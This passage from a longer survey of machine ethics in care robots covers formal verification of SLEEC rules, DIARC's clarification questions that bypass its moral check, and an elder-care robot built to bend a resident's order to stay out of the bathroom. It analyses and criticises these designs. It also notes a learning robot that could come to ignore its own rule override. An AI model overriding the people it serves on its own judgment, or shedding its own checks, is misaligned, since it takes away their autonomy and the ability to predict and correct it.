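In the painkiller example, a nurse may have given the resident an early dose and forgotten to record it. The robot then believes a dose is due and brings the box. It satisfies both proved properties, yet it helps the resident take a double dose. A proof can rule out missed violations caused by faulty logic, but not those caused by false inputs. If bad records or a poor camera image cause the discriminator to miss 3% of impermissible proposals, m in the earlier reliability formula is at least 0.03, however thorough the proof.

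Predictions can also be wrong. The 2019 robot's simulator assumed that a human stops when the robot gets close. If a resident instead walks on into danger, the robot still hasn't violated any proved property. The proofs also don't rule out dithering, because they cover one choice at a time.

*Probabilistic Model Checking*, a 2025 survey, describes a framework that accounts for the uncertainty of deep-learning perception when verifying a whole system, with applications to mobile robots and to monitoring drivers' attention. Such an analysis gives the probability that the robot will keep a rule, which is more useful to a nursing home than a proof that assumes perfect perception. But that probability is only as accurate as the camera's measured error rates.

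### Checking the rules themselves

Even when a robot follows its rules perfectly, the rules themselves may conflict or forbid something essential. Much recent work is on finding such faults in SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from a home-care robot. One rule requires the robot to call emergency services within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another requires a call within four minutes if someone is on the floor, but forbids any call for those four minutes if the person does not assent.

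Suppose a man falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. One rule requires the robot to call for help by the third minute, and another forbids it to call until the fourth. A model checker can find this conflict before anyone builds the robot. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. That removes the contradiction, but it also lets the robot call sooner against the man's wishes when there is no fire. A narrower repair would lift the ban only when the alarm sounds, and their description of the running robot gives the alarm priority.

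LEGOS-SLEEC, a tool published in 2025, analyses a whole set of rules together. Calinescu and colleagues use this approach to find a worse fault. The second rule forbids the robot to call for help when a person is unconscious, because an unconscious person can't assent. Their revised rule applies the ban only if the person is responsive, so the robot needs a way to detect responsiveness. The tool can't supply moral requirements that nobody thought of, so it can find such a fault only if someone has specified that the robot must be able to call help for an unconscious person.

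The same methods can check whether a robot's design follows the rules. In another example, the robot finishes fetching ingredients before it responds to a fall. The model checker returns a sequence of events in which the emergency call comes after the four-minute limit, so the engineers can see which delay to remove.

De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine rules for a robot that helps patients with diabetes through exercise and meals, and tested them while the software was running. In 750 randomly generated combinations of conditions, the software always produced the expected response, with an average delay of 76.1 milliseconds. If the test cases are representative, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.4% at the 95% confidence level. The results are good evidence that the software applies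 the rules correctly, but the conditions were simulated, so the tests did not measure how well the robot would recognise a patient in pain. The four experts who reviewed the rules all worked in computing-related fields, and a physiotherapist might have raised different objections.

*Formal Raising* (2026) proposes verifying ethical properties throughout an AI system's development. This would extend verification beyond a finished decision module, but the facts and rules would still have to be right.

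### Does trust require determinism?

In *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, Alaieri and Vellino (2016) argue that people can trust an autonomous robot only if they know its ethical principles and the robot applies them deterministically and predictably. A robot that keeps learning may make choices that nobody can foresee or explain. They cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users manipulated into posting racist remarks, and AlphaGo, a Go program whose developers struggled to explain some of its moves.

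A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, but a person can predict that output only if she knows both the rule and the input. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) discusses a care robot that opens the curtains on request unless the user is undressed, in which case it refuses and explains why. If the user is highly distressed, however, it opens them anyway. Suppose the robot refuses an undressed resident's request on Monday. On Tuesday she asks again after a bad night, and the robot classifies her as highly distressed and opens the curtains. This may surprise her even if she knows the rule, because she doesn't know how the robot has rated her distress.

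Thresholds can cause similar surprises. With the 1.5-metre threshold in the 2019 experiments, the robot might continue its errand if it predicts that someone will stop 1.51 metres from danger but intercept her if it predicts 1.49 metres, even though the two situations look identical to her.

A robot doesn't have to be deterministic to be trusted. Shim and Arkin's governor for Parkinson's patients may choose at random between rules of equal rank, but a user can still predict when the robot will step in. Determinism also doesn't distinguish rules from learning, since a trained network with fixed weights can be deterministic too. The important difference for a user is whether she can predict what the robot will do from things she can observe.

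Alaieri and Vellino argue more convincingly that people need explanations. They also recommend a hybrid robot that learns from experience but has fixed rules against catastrophic failures, and model checking suits those rules well. We can use the 2019 robot's logs to find out afterwards which belief led to a choice, but the resident at the window needs an explanation before the robot acts. The curtain rule already makes the robot explain a refusal. It could also make the robot say "You seem upset, so I'm going to open the curtains", and wait long enough for her to object.

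## When a reflex goes around the moral check: clarification requests in DIARC

A proof about a robot's decision module covers only the decisions that reach the module, and some of what a talking robot says bypasses it. Williams, Jackson and Lockshin pointed out in *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues* (2018) that a robot given an ambiguous instruction usually asks what the person means before any moral check has run. As a result, a robot that would never steal can still ask which cash box it should steal.

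One design with this fault was DIARC (Distributed Integrated Affect, Reflection and Cognition), a robot architecture developed by Matthias Scheutz, a roboticist at Tufts University, and his colleagues. *Novel Mechanisms for Natural Human-Robot Interactions in the DIARC Architecture* (Scheutz, Briggs and colleagues, 2013) traces the architecture to a 2005 competition in which robots were supposed to interact freely with people. Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, knew of no other robot architecture that could both reason about morality and ask for clarification.

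### How the question gets out

DIARC processes a spoken instruction in stages. A speech recogniser turns it into text, and a parser turns the text into a logical formula. The next component interprets indirect requests, so that "Can you get the ball?" counts as a request for the ball. Reference resolution then uses the robot's cameras and memory to identify the objects the words refer to. If each phrase fits exactly one object, the instruction goes to the goal manager, which looks for a sequence of actions that would carry it out.

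The moral check is part of the goal manager. It has a list of forbidden actions, such as destroying things, and a list of forbidden states, such as having picked up a fragile vase. If an instruction can't be carried out without a forbidden action or state, the robot refuses and gives the reason. The check happens before the robot moves, and it can also stop a plan partway if something forbidden turns up unexpectedly.

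In the older version of DIARC, when reference resolution found two possible objects for an instruction, it immediately triggered a question without passing the instruction to the goal manager. This saved time and was harmless as long as people asked for harmless things, such as cups. Williams and colleagues explain that the system was not considering any action at this stage, so a moral check would have had nothing to examine.

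Suppose an office has a green cash box and a red one, and the robot has a rule against stealing. An employee tells the robot to steal the cash box. The parser produces the goal steal(X), where X is the thing to steal, and reference resolution finds two equally good candidates for X, so the robot asks whether it should steal the green box or the red one. If the employee chooses green, the goal becomes steal(green box). The goal reaches the goal manager only at this point, and the robot refuses. The robot has stolen nothing, but its question suggested that it might steal either box, and it has refused only to steal the green one.

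Jackson and Williams explain this suggestion with two of the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, that speakers should ask only for relevant information and only for as much as they need. For example, a waiter who asks "still or sparkling?" implies that he will bring water. A robot that will refuse either way doesn't need to know the colour of the box, so a listener who takes the question seriously will conclude that the robot is willing to steal at least one.

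In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, Malle and Scheutz list moral communication separately from moral decision and action, and a robot can have one without the other. DIARC would have made the right decision about the cash box, but its question misrepresented that decision.

### What the question does to listeners

Williams and colleagues asked 47 people to imagine a robot with some rudimentary ethical training, standing in front of two important laboratory computers. The participants rated how permissible it would be for the robot to destroy one, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7. They then imagined telling the robot to destroy the computer and hearing it ask whether they meant the left one or the right one. When they rated the act again, the average had risen from 2.4 to 3.8. Their estimate of how permissible the robot would consider the act rose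 from 3.1 to 4.6.

All 47 participants read the same exchange, so the rise might have come from answering the same questions twice. In *Robot: Asker of Questions and Changer of Norms?*, Jackson and Williams (2018) therefore added a control group, who read about a robot asking which computer to *inspect*. In *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, Jackson and Williams (2019) replaced the text with videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, and changed the forbidden act to knocking over a computer.

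In both studies, the ratings rose more among people who encountered the objectionable question than in the control group. For people's own view of the act, the Bayes factor was 107 in the text study and 310 in the video study. A Bayes factor of 107 means that the results were 107 times more probable if the groups really differed than if they did not. The difference in the video study was large, at about one standard deviation, but with only 29 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.6 standard deviations.

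The people in the video study had only watched someone else talk to the robot, but their ratings changed about as much as those of the earlier readers, who had imagined giving the order themselves. If this holds up, a robot's question in a nursing home lounge could affect everyone who overhears it. Jackson and Williams did not know whether a voice assistant such as Siri would have the same effect. Williams and colleagues argue in *Voice in the Machine* that combining speech with a body creates risks that smart speakers don't have.

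A major weakness of the study is that the control groups encountered neither an objectionable question nor an objectionable request. Jackson and Williams concede that the human's request alone could have raised the ratings. It is also unclear what people inferred. They may have decided that damaging important equipment is acceptable, or that the computers weren't important after all, which would change their view of the facts but not the norm.

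### Checking every reading first

The repair runs the moral check before the robot asks anything. Jackson and Williams (2022), a longer journal version of the 2020 paper, describes it in the most detail. For each reading of the instruction, the robot makes a temporary copy of its knowledge of the world and searches for a plan in that copy. This simulation is purely logical, unlike Winfield's consequence engine, which simulates physical movement. The robot checks that no action or resulting state is forbidden and that the conditions for each action hold, then assumes that the action succeeds. A reading passes if the robot finds such a plan. Otherwise, the robot records why the reading failed, which may be that an action or state is forbidden or that the robot can't do what the person wants.

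What the robot says depends on how many readings pass. Jackson and Williams demonstrated this with a simulated robot, two notebooks and two vases:

| Instruction | Readings that pass | Robot's response |
|---|---|---|
| Get the notebook | Green and red | Asks which one |
| Get the vase | Plastic vase only | Announces that it assumes the plastic vase, explains why it can't get the fragile one, and gets the plastic one |
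| Destroy the notebook | None | Explains that it can't destroy either, and waits |

The robot handles the order to steal the cash box as in the last row. It tests steal(green box) and steal(red box), and both fail. It then says it cannot steal either box because stealing is forbidden, and it never asks the employee which one to take.

The response to "get the vase" is more debatable, because the robot acts on a guess. Jackson and Williams expect that most people who give such an instruction mean the permissible thing and would find a question tiresome. The guess can't make the robot break its rules, because the reading has already passed the check, but it can still be wrong. Suppose a resident asks for "my tablets" when she has vitamins and painkillers on the shelf, and no painkillers are due. The robot brings the vitamins and explains why it can't bring the painkillers, which seems fine.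 But if the shelf holds twenty boxes of medicine she can't have yet and one jar of vitamins, she probably didn't mean the vitamins. Jackson and Williams leave cases like this open, and suggest asking for confirmation when a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

### When there are too many readings

The robot needs one simulation for each reading, and ambiguous phrases multiply the readings. If an instruction has k ambiguous phrases, and the first could refer to n₁ things, the second to n₂ and so on, then

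number of readings = n₁ × n₂ × … × nₖ.

"Get the vase" has two readings, but "Take the thing to the place", an example from Jackson and Williams, could have thousands. In a home with 40 movable objects and 12 places to put them, it would have 480. If each simulation took 50 milliseconds (an invented figure), simulating them all would take 24 seconds, and the robot might then have to list hundreds of options.

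They suggest several ways to cope. The robot could check only the two or three likeliest readings, name the ones that pass, and add "or did you mean something else?" It could also skip the simulations and ask what "the thing" and "the place" mean. That would save the most computation, but it can bring back the original fault, because a robot that answers "smash the thing" by asking what "the thing" is sounds willing to smash something.

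Some rules forbid an action whatever its object, and for these the robot could check the verb first. If stealing is always wrong, the robot can reject steal(X) without considering each cash box that X could be. It could then say "I cannot steal because it is forbidden", which Jackson and Williams think might be better than the long sentence their program produces. This shortcut fails when a rule depends on the object or the setting. The robot may hit a baseball but not a person, so if someone says "hit it", the robot still has to work out what "it" could be.

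### Eighty viewers and a cash box

To test the repair, Jackson and Williams recruited 81 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk and excluded one who failed an attention check. The other 80 each watched one of two videos. In both, someone arrives at an empty office, decides they deserve a bonus for working alone, and asks Pepper to steal the cash box. Pepper either asks which box, as the older DIARC would, or refuses to steal either one, in the exact words that the new program generates. The viewers then answered questions on continuous scales, and Jackson and Williams compared the two groups using one-tailed Bayesian t-tests.

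| Prediction about the video with the refusal | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| The robot seems more intelligent | 798 |
| Its response seems more appropriate | 7,691 |
| Viewers find it less permissible for the robot to comply | 18.7 |
| Viewers think the robot finds it less permissible to comply | 12,924 |

Both groups heard the same request to steal, so the request can't explain the differences between them, although it might have in the earlier studies. The largest Bayes factor is unsurprising, because Pepper had just told one group that stealing was forbidden. The difference in the viewers' own moral judgment matters more. Its Bayes factor of 18.7 is much smaller but still counts as strong evidence.

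The viewers gave no ratings before the video, and there were only two groups, so the experiment can't show whether the question weakened the norm against stealing or the refusal strengthened it. A third video in which Pepper did not reply would have helped to separate these effects. Jackson and Williams claim only that their method reinforced the norm or at least avoided weakening it.

The video with the question also ends too early, because in a real conversation the employee would then choose a box and the robot would refuse. Jackson and Williams think this refusal might shrink the differences but would not remove them, and that the repaired robot would still refuse two turns sooner, but they did not test this. The 2022 paper reports data from the same 80 viewers, so it is not a replication.

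The experiment covered only one crime and one robot, and it measured survey answers, so it can't show whether people would behave differently or how long the effect would last. It also did not test the case where only one reading passes the moral check and the robot acts on a guess, or whether people come to dislike a robot that refuses so bluntly. Jackson and Williams cite earlier work in which people liked a robot less when the politeness of its refusal did not match the severity of the offence. *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality for Robotic Norm Violation Response* (2022) treats how strongly a robot should respond as an open research problem.

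### What a check has to cover

DIARC's rule against stealing was sound all along, and the repair left it alone. What changed was which outputs depended on the check. If m is the discriminator's miss rate, as before, and b is the share of impermissible outputs that go around it, the share that gets through is

b + (1 − b)m.

If one impermissible output in ten goes around the check, a discriminator that never makes a mistake still lets 10% through.

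Arkin's governor avoids this problem for weapons because no lethal response can bypass it. Designers can more easily overlook speech, because it can't physically hurt anyone. Scheutz (2016), in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, argues that designers should integrate moral reasoning deeply into a robot's architecture because simple fixes to its decision rules will not be enough. He may be right, but deep integration doesn't help with outputs that bypass the moral reasoning. DIARC's moral reasoning was already inside the goal manager, and the clarification request still bypassed it.

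Other components can cause the same problem. A speech recogniser may confuse "brake" with "break" and pass on only its best guess. "Can you punch Shaun?" may be a request or a question about the robot's abilities. Jackson and Williams say their method would handle these cases if each component passed on all its plausible readings, though that would multiply the number of simulations again.

The repair also tests only the acts that a question mentions, not the act of asking it. Suppose a resident in a full dining room asks for her tablets, and she is allowed to take either her antidepressants or her heart pills now. Both readings pass the check, so the robot asks aloud which she wants, and everyone at the table learns what she takes. *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction* (Jackson and Williams, 2021) defines a social action as any action that threatens or affirms someone's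 "face", which includes the wish for other people's approval. By that definition, asking a question and refusing a request are both social actions, and each needs its own check.

A designer could add a second gate just before speech output to check every finished sentence, including any written by a language model. For the tablets, a simple rule might be enough, such as never naming a medicine when other people can hear. The cash box case is harder because the gate would have to predict what listeners will infer. A rule against any sentence containing the word "steal" would block both the question about the two boxes and the refusal.

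## When the rule is wrong: a care robot that may bend it

The people who write a discriminator's rules can't foresee every case, so a robot that always enforces those rules will sometimes block the better act. *Immune Moral Models?* (Ramanayake, Wicke and Nallur, 2021) describes a self-driving car that has learned from human drivers to avoid an accident by breaking a traffic rule. A governor that enforces the traffic rules may stop the car from doing so.

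Professionals in health care and other services sometimes deliberately break a rule to help someone. Researchers call this *pro-social rule breaking*, or rule bending. Ramanayake, Wicke and Nallur asked people to imagine distributing COVID-19 vaccines under a rule that reserved them for a high-risk group. Participants could break the rule by giving a few doses to social influencers, which might do more good overall. Their choices were related to how much the people affected stood to gain, but neither strict rule-following nor utilitarianism fully explained those choices.

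### How the robot decides to bend a rule

Rajitha Ramanayake and Vivek Nallur, computer scientists at University College Dublin, then built what they believed was the first artificial agent that could bend rules in this way. Their 2023 paper, *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment*, describes a simulated robot that follows an elderly resident around her home and records her daily activities, so that others can spot signs of cognitive decline. She orders it not to follow her into the bathroom. Her visits there last ten minutes on average, with a standard deviation of five minutes. If she stays much longer, she may have fallen or may just be taking her time. The robot can stay outside, go in or go to its charging station.

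It has three rules:

- After an order to stay out of a room, don't enter it until the same resident lifts the order.
- If the resident says to move away, move away.
- Don't go to charge while the battery is above 25%.

The robot's ordinary controller proposes several actions, and an ethical layer, which acts as the override, chooses among them. The layer first checks which rules each action would break, then scores each action for the resident's autonomy, her wellbeing and the robot's own availability. Obeying an order adds 1 to the autonomy score, and disobeying one subtracts 0.7.

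The layer repeats all this at every step, which is 30 seconds of simulated time, so no special event has to trigger a second look at the rule. While the robot waits at the door, the main thing that changes is the wellbeing score for staying outside. With the resident's health set to its maximum, as it was in these simulations, the score is

W = 2 / (1 + e^(k(T − 30))) − 1,

where T is the number of steps since the robot last saw her. The 30 is her average visit plus one standard deviation, or 15 minutes. The score is positive before that point and negative after it. The constant k is about 0.06 for someone with no past emergencies and 0.37 for someone with three, which makes the drop steeper. Going in to look for her always scores 0.7.

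The second stage also uses a store of cases, each with an expert opinion on whether the action was acceptable. One experienced elder-care practitioner validated the cases. The robot finds the three cases most similar to the present one and takes a weighted vote. A case at distance d has a weight of 1/d, capped at 5. Suppose experts accepted going in for a case at distance 0.1 but rejected it for cases at 0.5 and 1.0. The vote is then 5 to 3 in favour of going in.

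Whoever sets up the robot also gives it a "character", a number from 1 to 10 for each value. Here wellbeing got a 9, and autonomy and availability got a 3 each. The robot bends a rule only if the expert cases and its character both support an action that the rule forbids.

### Five visits to the bathroom

Ramanayake and Nallur compared this robot with one that only followed the three rules and with a utilitarian one that added up the scores. Step numbers start from the beginning of each run, and the resident seems to enter the bathroom at about step 13.

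| Case | Rules only | Utilitarian | Rule-bending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ten-minute visit | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out |
| 2. She never comes out | Stays out | Goes in at step 271 | Goes in at step 43 |
| 3. Twenty-minute visit | Stays out | Stays out | Goes in at step 43 |
| 4. Battery at 8% | Charges at step 26 | Charges at step 1, looks for her at 9, charges at 36, looks again at 44 | Charges at step 26, looks for her at 47 |
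| 5. Three past emergencies | Stays out | Goes in at step 82 | Goes in at step 23 |

In the first case, all three robots respect her order. In the second, the robot that only follows rules waits outside indefinitely, while the rule-bending robot goes in after about 15 minutes. Ramanayake and Nallur point out that the other two robots might be too late to get her help.

In the third case she is fine, and the rule-bending robot walks in on her about five minutes before she would have come out. Ramanayake and Nallur count this as a failure and attribute it to the robot being unable to see through the wall. But at step 43 the robot has the same information as in the second case, so it makes the same decision, which leads to a rescue in one case and an intrusion in the other. If the lengths of her visits follow a normal distribution, about one in six lasts more than 15 minutes, and the robot would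 walk in on her during all of those.

In the fourth case, the robot stayed near her until step 26 because its character did not favour charging, although the expert cases did from step 13. Ramanayake and Nallur take this as a sign that the system can restrain itself. The utilitarian robot left as soon as the run began.

The fifth case is more troubling than they suggest. Step 23 is only about five minutes into the visit, and roughly five visits in six last longer than that, so a resident with three past emergencies would have almost no privacy in her bathroom. The early entry probably comes from the expert cases, because the wellbeing formula works backwards at this point. After five minutes out of sight, it gives a resident with no past emergencies 0.53 and one with three almost 1. Ramanayake and Nallur do say that they made the formulas for the simulator and that a real robot would need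 more accurate ones. The visit's listed length of ten minutes is also hard to reconcile with the utilitarian robot going in at step 82, more than 20 minutes after she should have left.

The utilitarian robot is a weak comparison. Going in scores 0, because the gain of 0.7 in wellbeing cancels the loss of 0.7 in autonomy. Staying out scores 1 for obedience plus a wellbeing score that falls towards −1 without reaching it, so its total is always slightly higher. By step 271 the difference is a few millionths, and the robot probably goes in only because of rounding. If the loss for disobedience were 0.5 instead of 0.7, the robot would go in at about step 80.

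The rules-only robot is also a weak baseline. With an added rule to stay out for 15 minutes and then go in, it would match the rule-bending robot in the first three cases. Ramanayake and Nallur left the rules incomplete on purpose, because real rule sets, such as those for roads and health care, also have gaps. That's fair, but it means the simulation compares rule bending with a rule set whose gap the designers already knew about.

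None of the three robots could knock or call through the door before opening it. A human carer would do so, and the answer would usually settle whether to go in. Adding "ask if she is all right" to the robots' list of actions might improve all three more than any change to their ethics.

### Changing the robot's character

Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) argue that ethical requirements vary so much by region, and can change so quickly, that no single robot could suit every place. Building a separate robot for each place is difficult with existing techniques, so they propose adjusting the robot's character instead. They base this on virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character behind it. In another simulated elder-care home, they showed that changing the character settings changed how the robot treated the resident. They also asked ethicists to look for shortcomings in the robot's responses.

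In the 2023 design, if a family set autonomy to 9 and wellbeing to 3, the robot's character should more often veto going in, even when the expert cases favour it. But even with wellbeing set to 10, the robot would go in only if the expert cases agreed. This sensibly limits what anyone with access to the settings can make the robot do.

In the 2023 paper, the person or organisation authorised to set up the robot chooses its settings, and this need not be the resident. A care company worried about lawsuits might choose a high number for wellbeing regardless of what the resident wants. Vanderelst and Winfield advised against adjustable ethics settings for this kind of reason. Tuning also makes it harder to predict a robot's behaviour from its model. A nurse who works in two homes could find that the same model stays out of the bathroom in one and goes in after 15 minutes in the other.

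### When people accept cutting in line

Exceptions can also come from ordinary people's judgments. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied the rule against cutting in line. They recruited 407 people through Mechanical Turk and kept 301 after an attention check. Each participant imagined a line at a deli, a bathroom or an airport security check, and read about people who wanted to skip it. There were 25 reasons for skipping in all, and participants said whether each was acceptable, yes or no. They also estimated how much better or worse off the person cutting and the people waiting would be, and what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same.

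Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024) report the answers for each reason in the journal version, which has the same title. The rough figures are below. The fractions fit about 400 respondents, so they seem to include people who failed the attention check.

| Reason for cutting in line | Share who accept it |
|---|---|
| Deli: a diabetic urgently needs sugar | 89% |
| Deli: a customer dropped his soup spoon | 86% |
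| Airport: the flight leaves in 20 minutes | 59% |
| Deli: a customer wants more tap water | 56% |
| Deli: questions about next week's catering order | 31% |
| Deli: a customer wants to order a sandwich | 21% |
| Airport: the flight leaves in three hours | 19% |

No simple rule produces this pattern. For example, a rule that people may cut in line as long as they don't want the main thing the line is for fails in two cases. Nearly everyone lets the diabetic cut, although he wants to buy food. Most people make the catering customer wait, although he only has questions. Of all the estimates, the one about everyone doing the same was most closely related to the verdicts. The benefit to the person cutting had no clear effect.

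Awad and colleagues propose a change to the dual-process theory. In their version, the fast process applies the rule, as in Greene's, but the slow process determines when to override it, by weighing consequences and considering what everyone could agree to. The slow component of Arkin's governor only enforces rules, so no part of the governor determines when to override them.

The evidence for the slow process is indirect. Verdicts correlated with estimates of harm, but people may have judged first and then given estimates to match, as Haidt's model would suggest. Half the participants made the estimates before judging, and this made no significant difference to verdicts in any of the 25 scenarios. Awad and colleagues infer that people had already weighed the consequences unprompted, but the result is also consistent with the weighing having no effect on verdicts.

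Their model, called a SEP-net (for scenario, evaluation and preference), has three layers. The first describes the situation, here the location and the reason. The second contains the estimates of harm and benefit, and the third gives the verdict. A direct link from the first layer to the third represents the fast rule, such as "never at an airport", while the route through the second layer represents weighing reasons. In the simplest version, the program sorts each estimate into one of four bands and looks up the verdict that most people whose estimates fell in that band gave for the same reason and location. It then takes roughly a majority vote of these verdicts and uses the location to break ties.

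This version predicted 78.7% of individual verdicts correctly, the same as XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, with its default settings. Guessing the more common verdict for each reason would score about 72%, so knowing what each person thought of the consequences adds only about seven points. A robot in a deli would lack those judgments, which are the model's most useful input, and would have to estimate the consequences itself. The model predicts what people accept, which Awad and colleagues distinguish from what is right. They warn that sensitive uses such as health care would need careful modelling.

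### Strict rules or exceptions

In the second bathroom case, the strict robot's refusal to go in is a false alarm. In the third, the rule-bending robot's entry is a missed violation. Allowing exceptions therefore reduces false alarms but increases missed violations, and which matters more depends on how often each situation comes up. Suppose the resident falls on one visit in a thousand (an invented figure). A robot that goes in after 15 minutes would intrude on about 160 harmless visits for every fall it found. We can't estimate the real ratio from the simulations, because they consist of five cases that the researchers chose. They also don't show how the resident would react. She might get used to the robot, or she might start locking the door, which would leave her less safe than before.

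Supporters of strict rules can argue that her order is useful to her only if the robot obeys it. She knows what "don't follow me" means, but to predict what the rule-bending robot will do, even if it is deterministic, she would need to know her own average visit length, her emergency count, the character settings and the stored cases. A strict rule is also easier to test and to prove things about, and when it turns out to be wrong, engineers can correct it in a way everyone can read. "I'll knock after 15 minutes and call a nurse if you don't answer" is also an exception to her order, but she can plan around it.

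The case for letting a care robot make exceptions is that rule-writers can't foresee every situation, and residents will be hurt before anyone finds some of the gaps in the rules. A robot that can compare a new situation with what experts did in similar ones has a chance of doing better than a rule with a gap in it. Following rules strictly can also make a robot's behavior surprising. Awad and colleagues use the legal philosophers' example of a ban on vehicles in a park, which, read literally, keeps out ambulances. People expect the ambulance to go in anyway, so a robot driver that stopped at the gate would surprise them.

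This last argument works only where people agree. A robot that let the diabetic go first would surprise about one person in nine, but in the tap water case it would surprise nearly half of people whatever it did. Exceptions that almost everyone would make leave the robot nearly as predictable as before. When people are split, exceptions make it much less predictable, so an announced rule seems better, even a somewhat arbitrary one.

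Designers can also use exceptions to improve the rules. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose a system that penalises some kinds of disobedience but logs them as a sign that the rule may need reform. If the care robot kept such a log, its designers might notice after a month that it nearly always went in at 15 minutes, and write that into the rule.

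Amanda Sharkey, of the University of Sheffield, thinks it is more responsible to keep robots out of situations that demand moral competence. For the bathroom, that might mean a pull cord by the toilet and a fall sensor in the floor, both of which would alert a nurse. The sensor would miss some falls and raise some false alarms, but the robot could stay outside, as the woman in the bathroom asked.

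## Deciding when the slow process runs

The simulated care robot outside the bathroom rechecked its rules every 30 seconds, so nothing had to trigger the check. This works for a robot waiting in a corridor, but a robot that is talking or carrying a tray may make several decisions a second, and it will often act too late if each one has to wait for a slow check. The designer can instead run the check only when it is needed, but then another part of the robot has to detect when that is.

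When the moral check runs only on demand, the designer deliberately lets some outputs bypass it, whereas in DIARC the question about the cash boxes bypassed it by accident. The earlier formula, b + (1 − b)m, still gives the share of violations that get through, where b is now the share of impermissible proposals that don't trigger the check and m is still the discriminator's miss rate.

In theory, an agent should keep thinking as long as the benefit of another step outweighs the time and effort it takes. *Individual differences in the cognitive mechanisms of planning strategy discovery* (2025) describes this as a series of choices between performing one more mental computation and acting on current beliefs. Finding the best policy for these choices is often intractable, and one hypothesis is that people approximate it by trial and error. In *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?*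 (2022), participants planned by clicking, and they planned less when clicks cost more in settings where planning brought less benefit.

### Learning which strategy to trust

Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2023) applied the same idea to moral choices in *A reinforcement-learning meta-control architecture*. Their model learns how much weight to give to moral rules and how much to cost-benefit reasoning, meaning a simple estimate of how many people each option is likely to help or harm. They suggested it could make AI decisions safer, but they tested it against people's choices, not on a robot.

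Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, describe two versions of the learning rule. The simpler one stores a value, Q, for each strategy. After every decision, the agent evaluates how morally good the decision was (E) and updates the value of the strategy that produced it:

new Q = old Q + α(E − old Q).

The term in brackets is the prediction error, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The higher a strategy's Q, the more likely the agent is to use it.

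Suppose the robot outside the bathroom learned this way. In this invented example, evaluations range from −100 to 100, the learning rate is 0.2, and the starting values are 20 for rules and 10 for cost-benefit reasoning. The robot follows the rule and stays out, and the resident turns out to have been lying on the floor. If the evaluation is −80, the value for rules becomes 20 + 0.2 × (−80 − 20) = 0. Cost-benefit reasoning, still at 10, now has the higher value and will probably determine the next decision. With a learning rate of 0.8, the value for rules would fall to −60. It might then stay low for a long time, because the agent updates only the strategy it uses.

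The other version estimates how likely each strategy is to lead to a good outcome. It uses a beta distribution, which amounts to keeping a count of good and bad outcomes. If the count starts at one of each, and following rules has since led to three good outcomes and one bad one, the estimate is 4/6, or 67%. One more bad outcome lowers it to 4/7, or 57%.

To see whether people learn like this, Maier and colleagues ran four online experiments with 2,328 participants in total. Each person faced 13 dilemmas and saw the outcome of every choice before the next one. In one dilemma, a ferry is sinking and a man frozen by fear or cold is blocking a rope ladder. Pushing him off would probably kill him but let the people below him escape. For half the participants, breaking the rule always worked, so pushing him saved the others. For the rest, keeping the rule always worked. If they left the man alone,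 he soon fell off by himself, and if they pushed him, he took the ladder with him. In other dilemmas, answering yes meant keeping a rule, for example by quitting a job that involved animal experiments, so nobody could succeed by always answering yes.

In the first experiment, the share of people choosing the cost-benefit option rose from 52% to 68% over the 13 dilemmas when that option worked, and fell from 56% to 44% when following rules worked. This learning also affected other decisions. In the fourth experiment, participants took part in a seemingly unrelated study by other researchers an average of two hours later. Among those whose earlier choices showed that they had learned about strategies, attitudes to sacrificing people for the greater good and the division of money between charities still differed depending on which strategy had worked. The effect on donations was weaker among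 participants as a whole. It was barely significant in the second experiment and not significant in the third, which had 834 participants.

People learned to rely on cost-benefit reasoning more readily than on moral rules. When cost-benefit reasoning worked, models of strategy learning best explained the choices of 86% to 93% of participants. When rules worked, they best explained only 28% to 42%, and most of the others seemed to learn only whether acting or holding back had turned out well. Maier and colleagues suggest this is because people can count costs and benefits in one way but must choose among many moral rules, and learning that "do not kill" works well is little help in a dilemma involving fraud. A robot that learned the same way might learn to break rules more easily than to keep them.

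The outcomes in these experiments were also unusually consistent, since one strategy always worked. Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues (2025) used noisier outcomes in *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*. 130 people decided 125 times whether to send a runaway wagon towards a colleague on a closed track or towards a city's water reservoir. A faulty computer reversed the decision 30% of the time, and either track could end well or badly. When the computer worked, participants repeated their previous choice 90% of the time after a good outcome and 87% after a bad one. When it failed, they repeated it 89% of the time whatever the outcome. They apparently understood that a result caused by the computer was weak evidence about their choice. But a difference of three percentage points is small, and outcomes in a nursing home are likely to be at least as noisy.

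The main objection to using this in a robot is that the robot would apply the lesson to a whole strategy. After the fall in the bathroom, it would rely less on all its rules, including the rule about painkillers. If its rules are in the discriminator, it has in effect learned to ignore its own override. A designer could prevent this by fixing the weight of the gravest prohibitions and letting the robot adjust only the rest.

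What the robot learns also depends on which consequences it records. *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions* (UC Irvine, 2026), an announcement of a talk by Lieder, describes the same problem in people. People who attend to how their choices affected distant strangers learn to give strangers more consideration, while those who attend mainly to their own group become more tribal. A robot that can detect a fall but not embarrassment would learn only from the falls, and would probably enter the bathroom more and more often.

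### Triggers in a computer game

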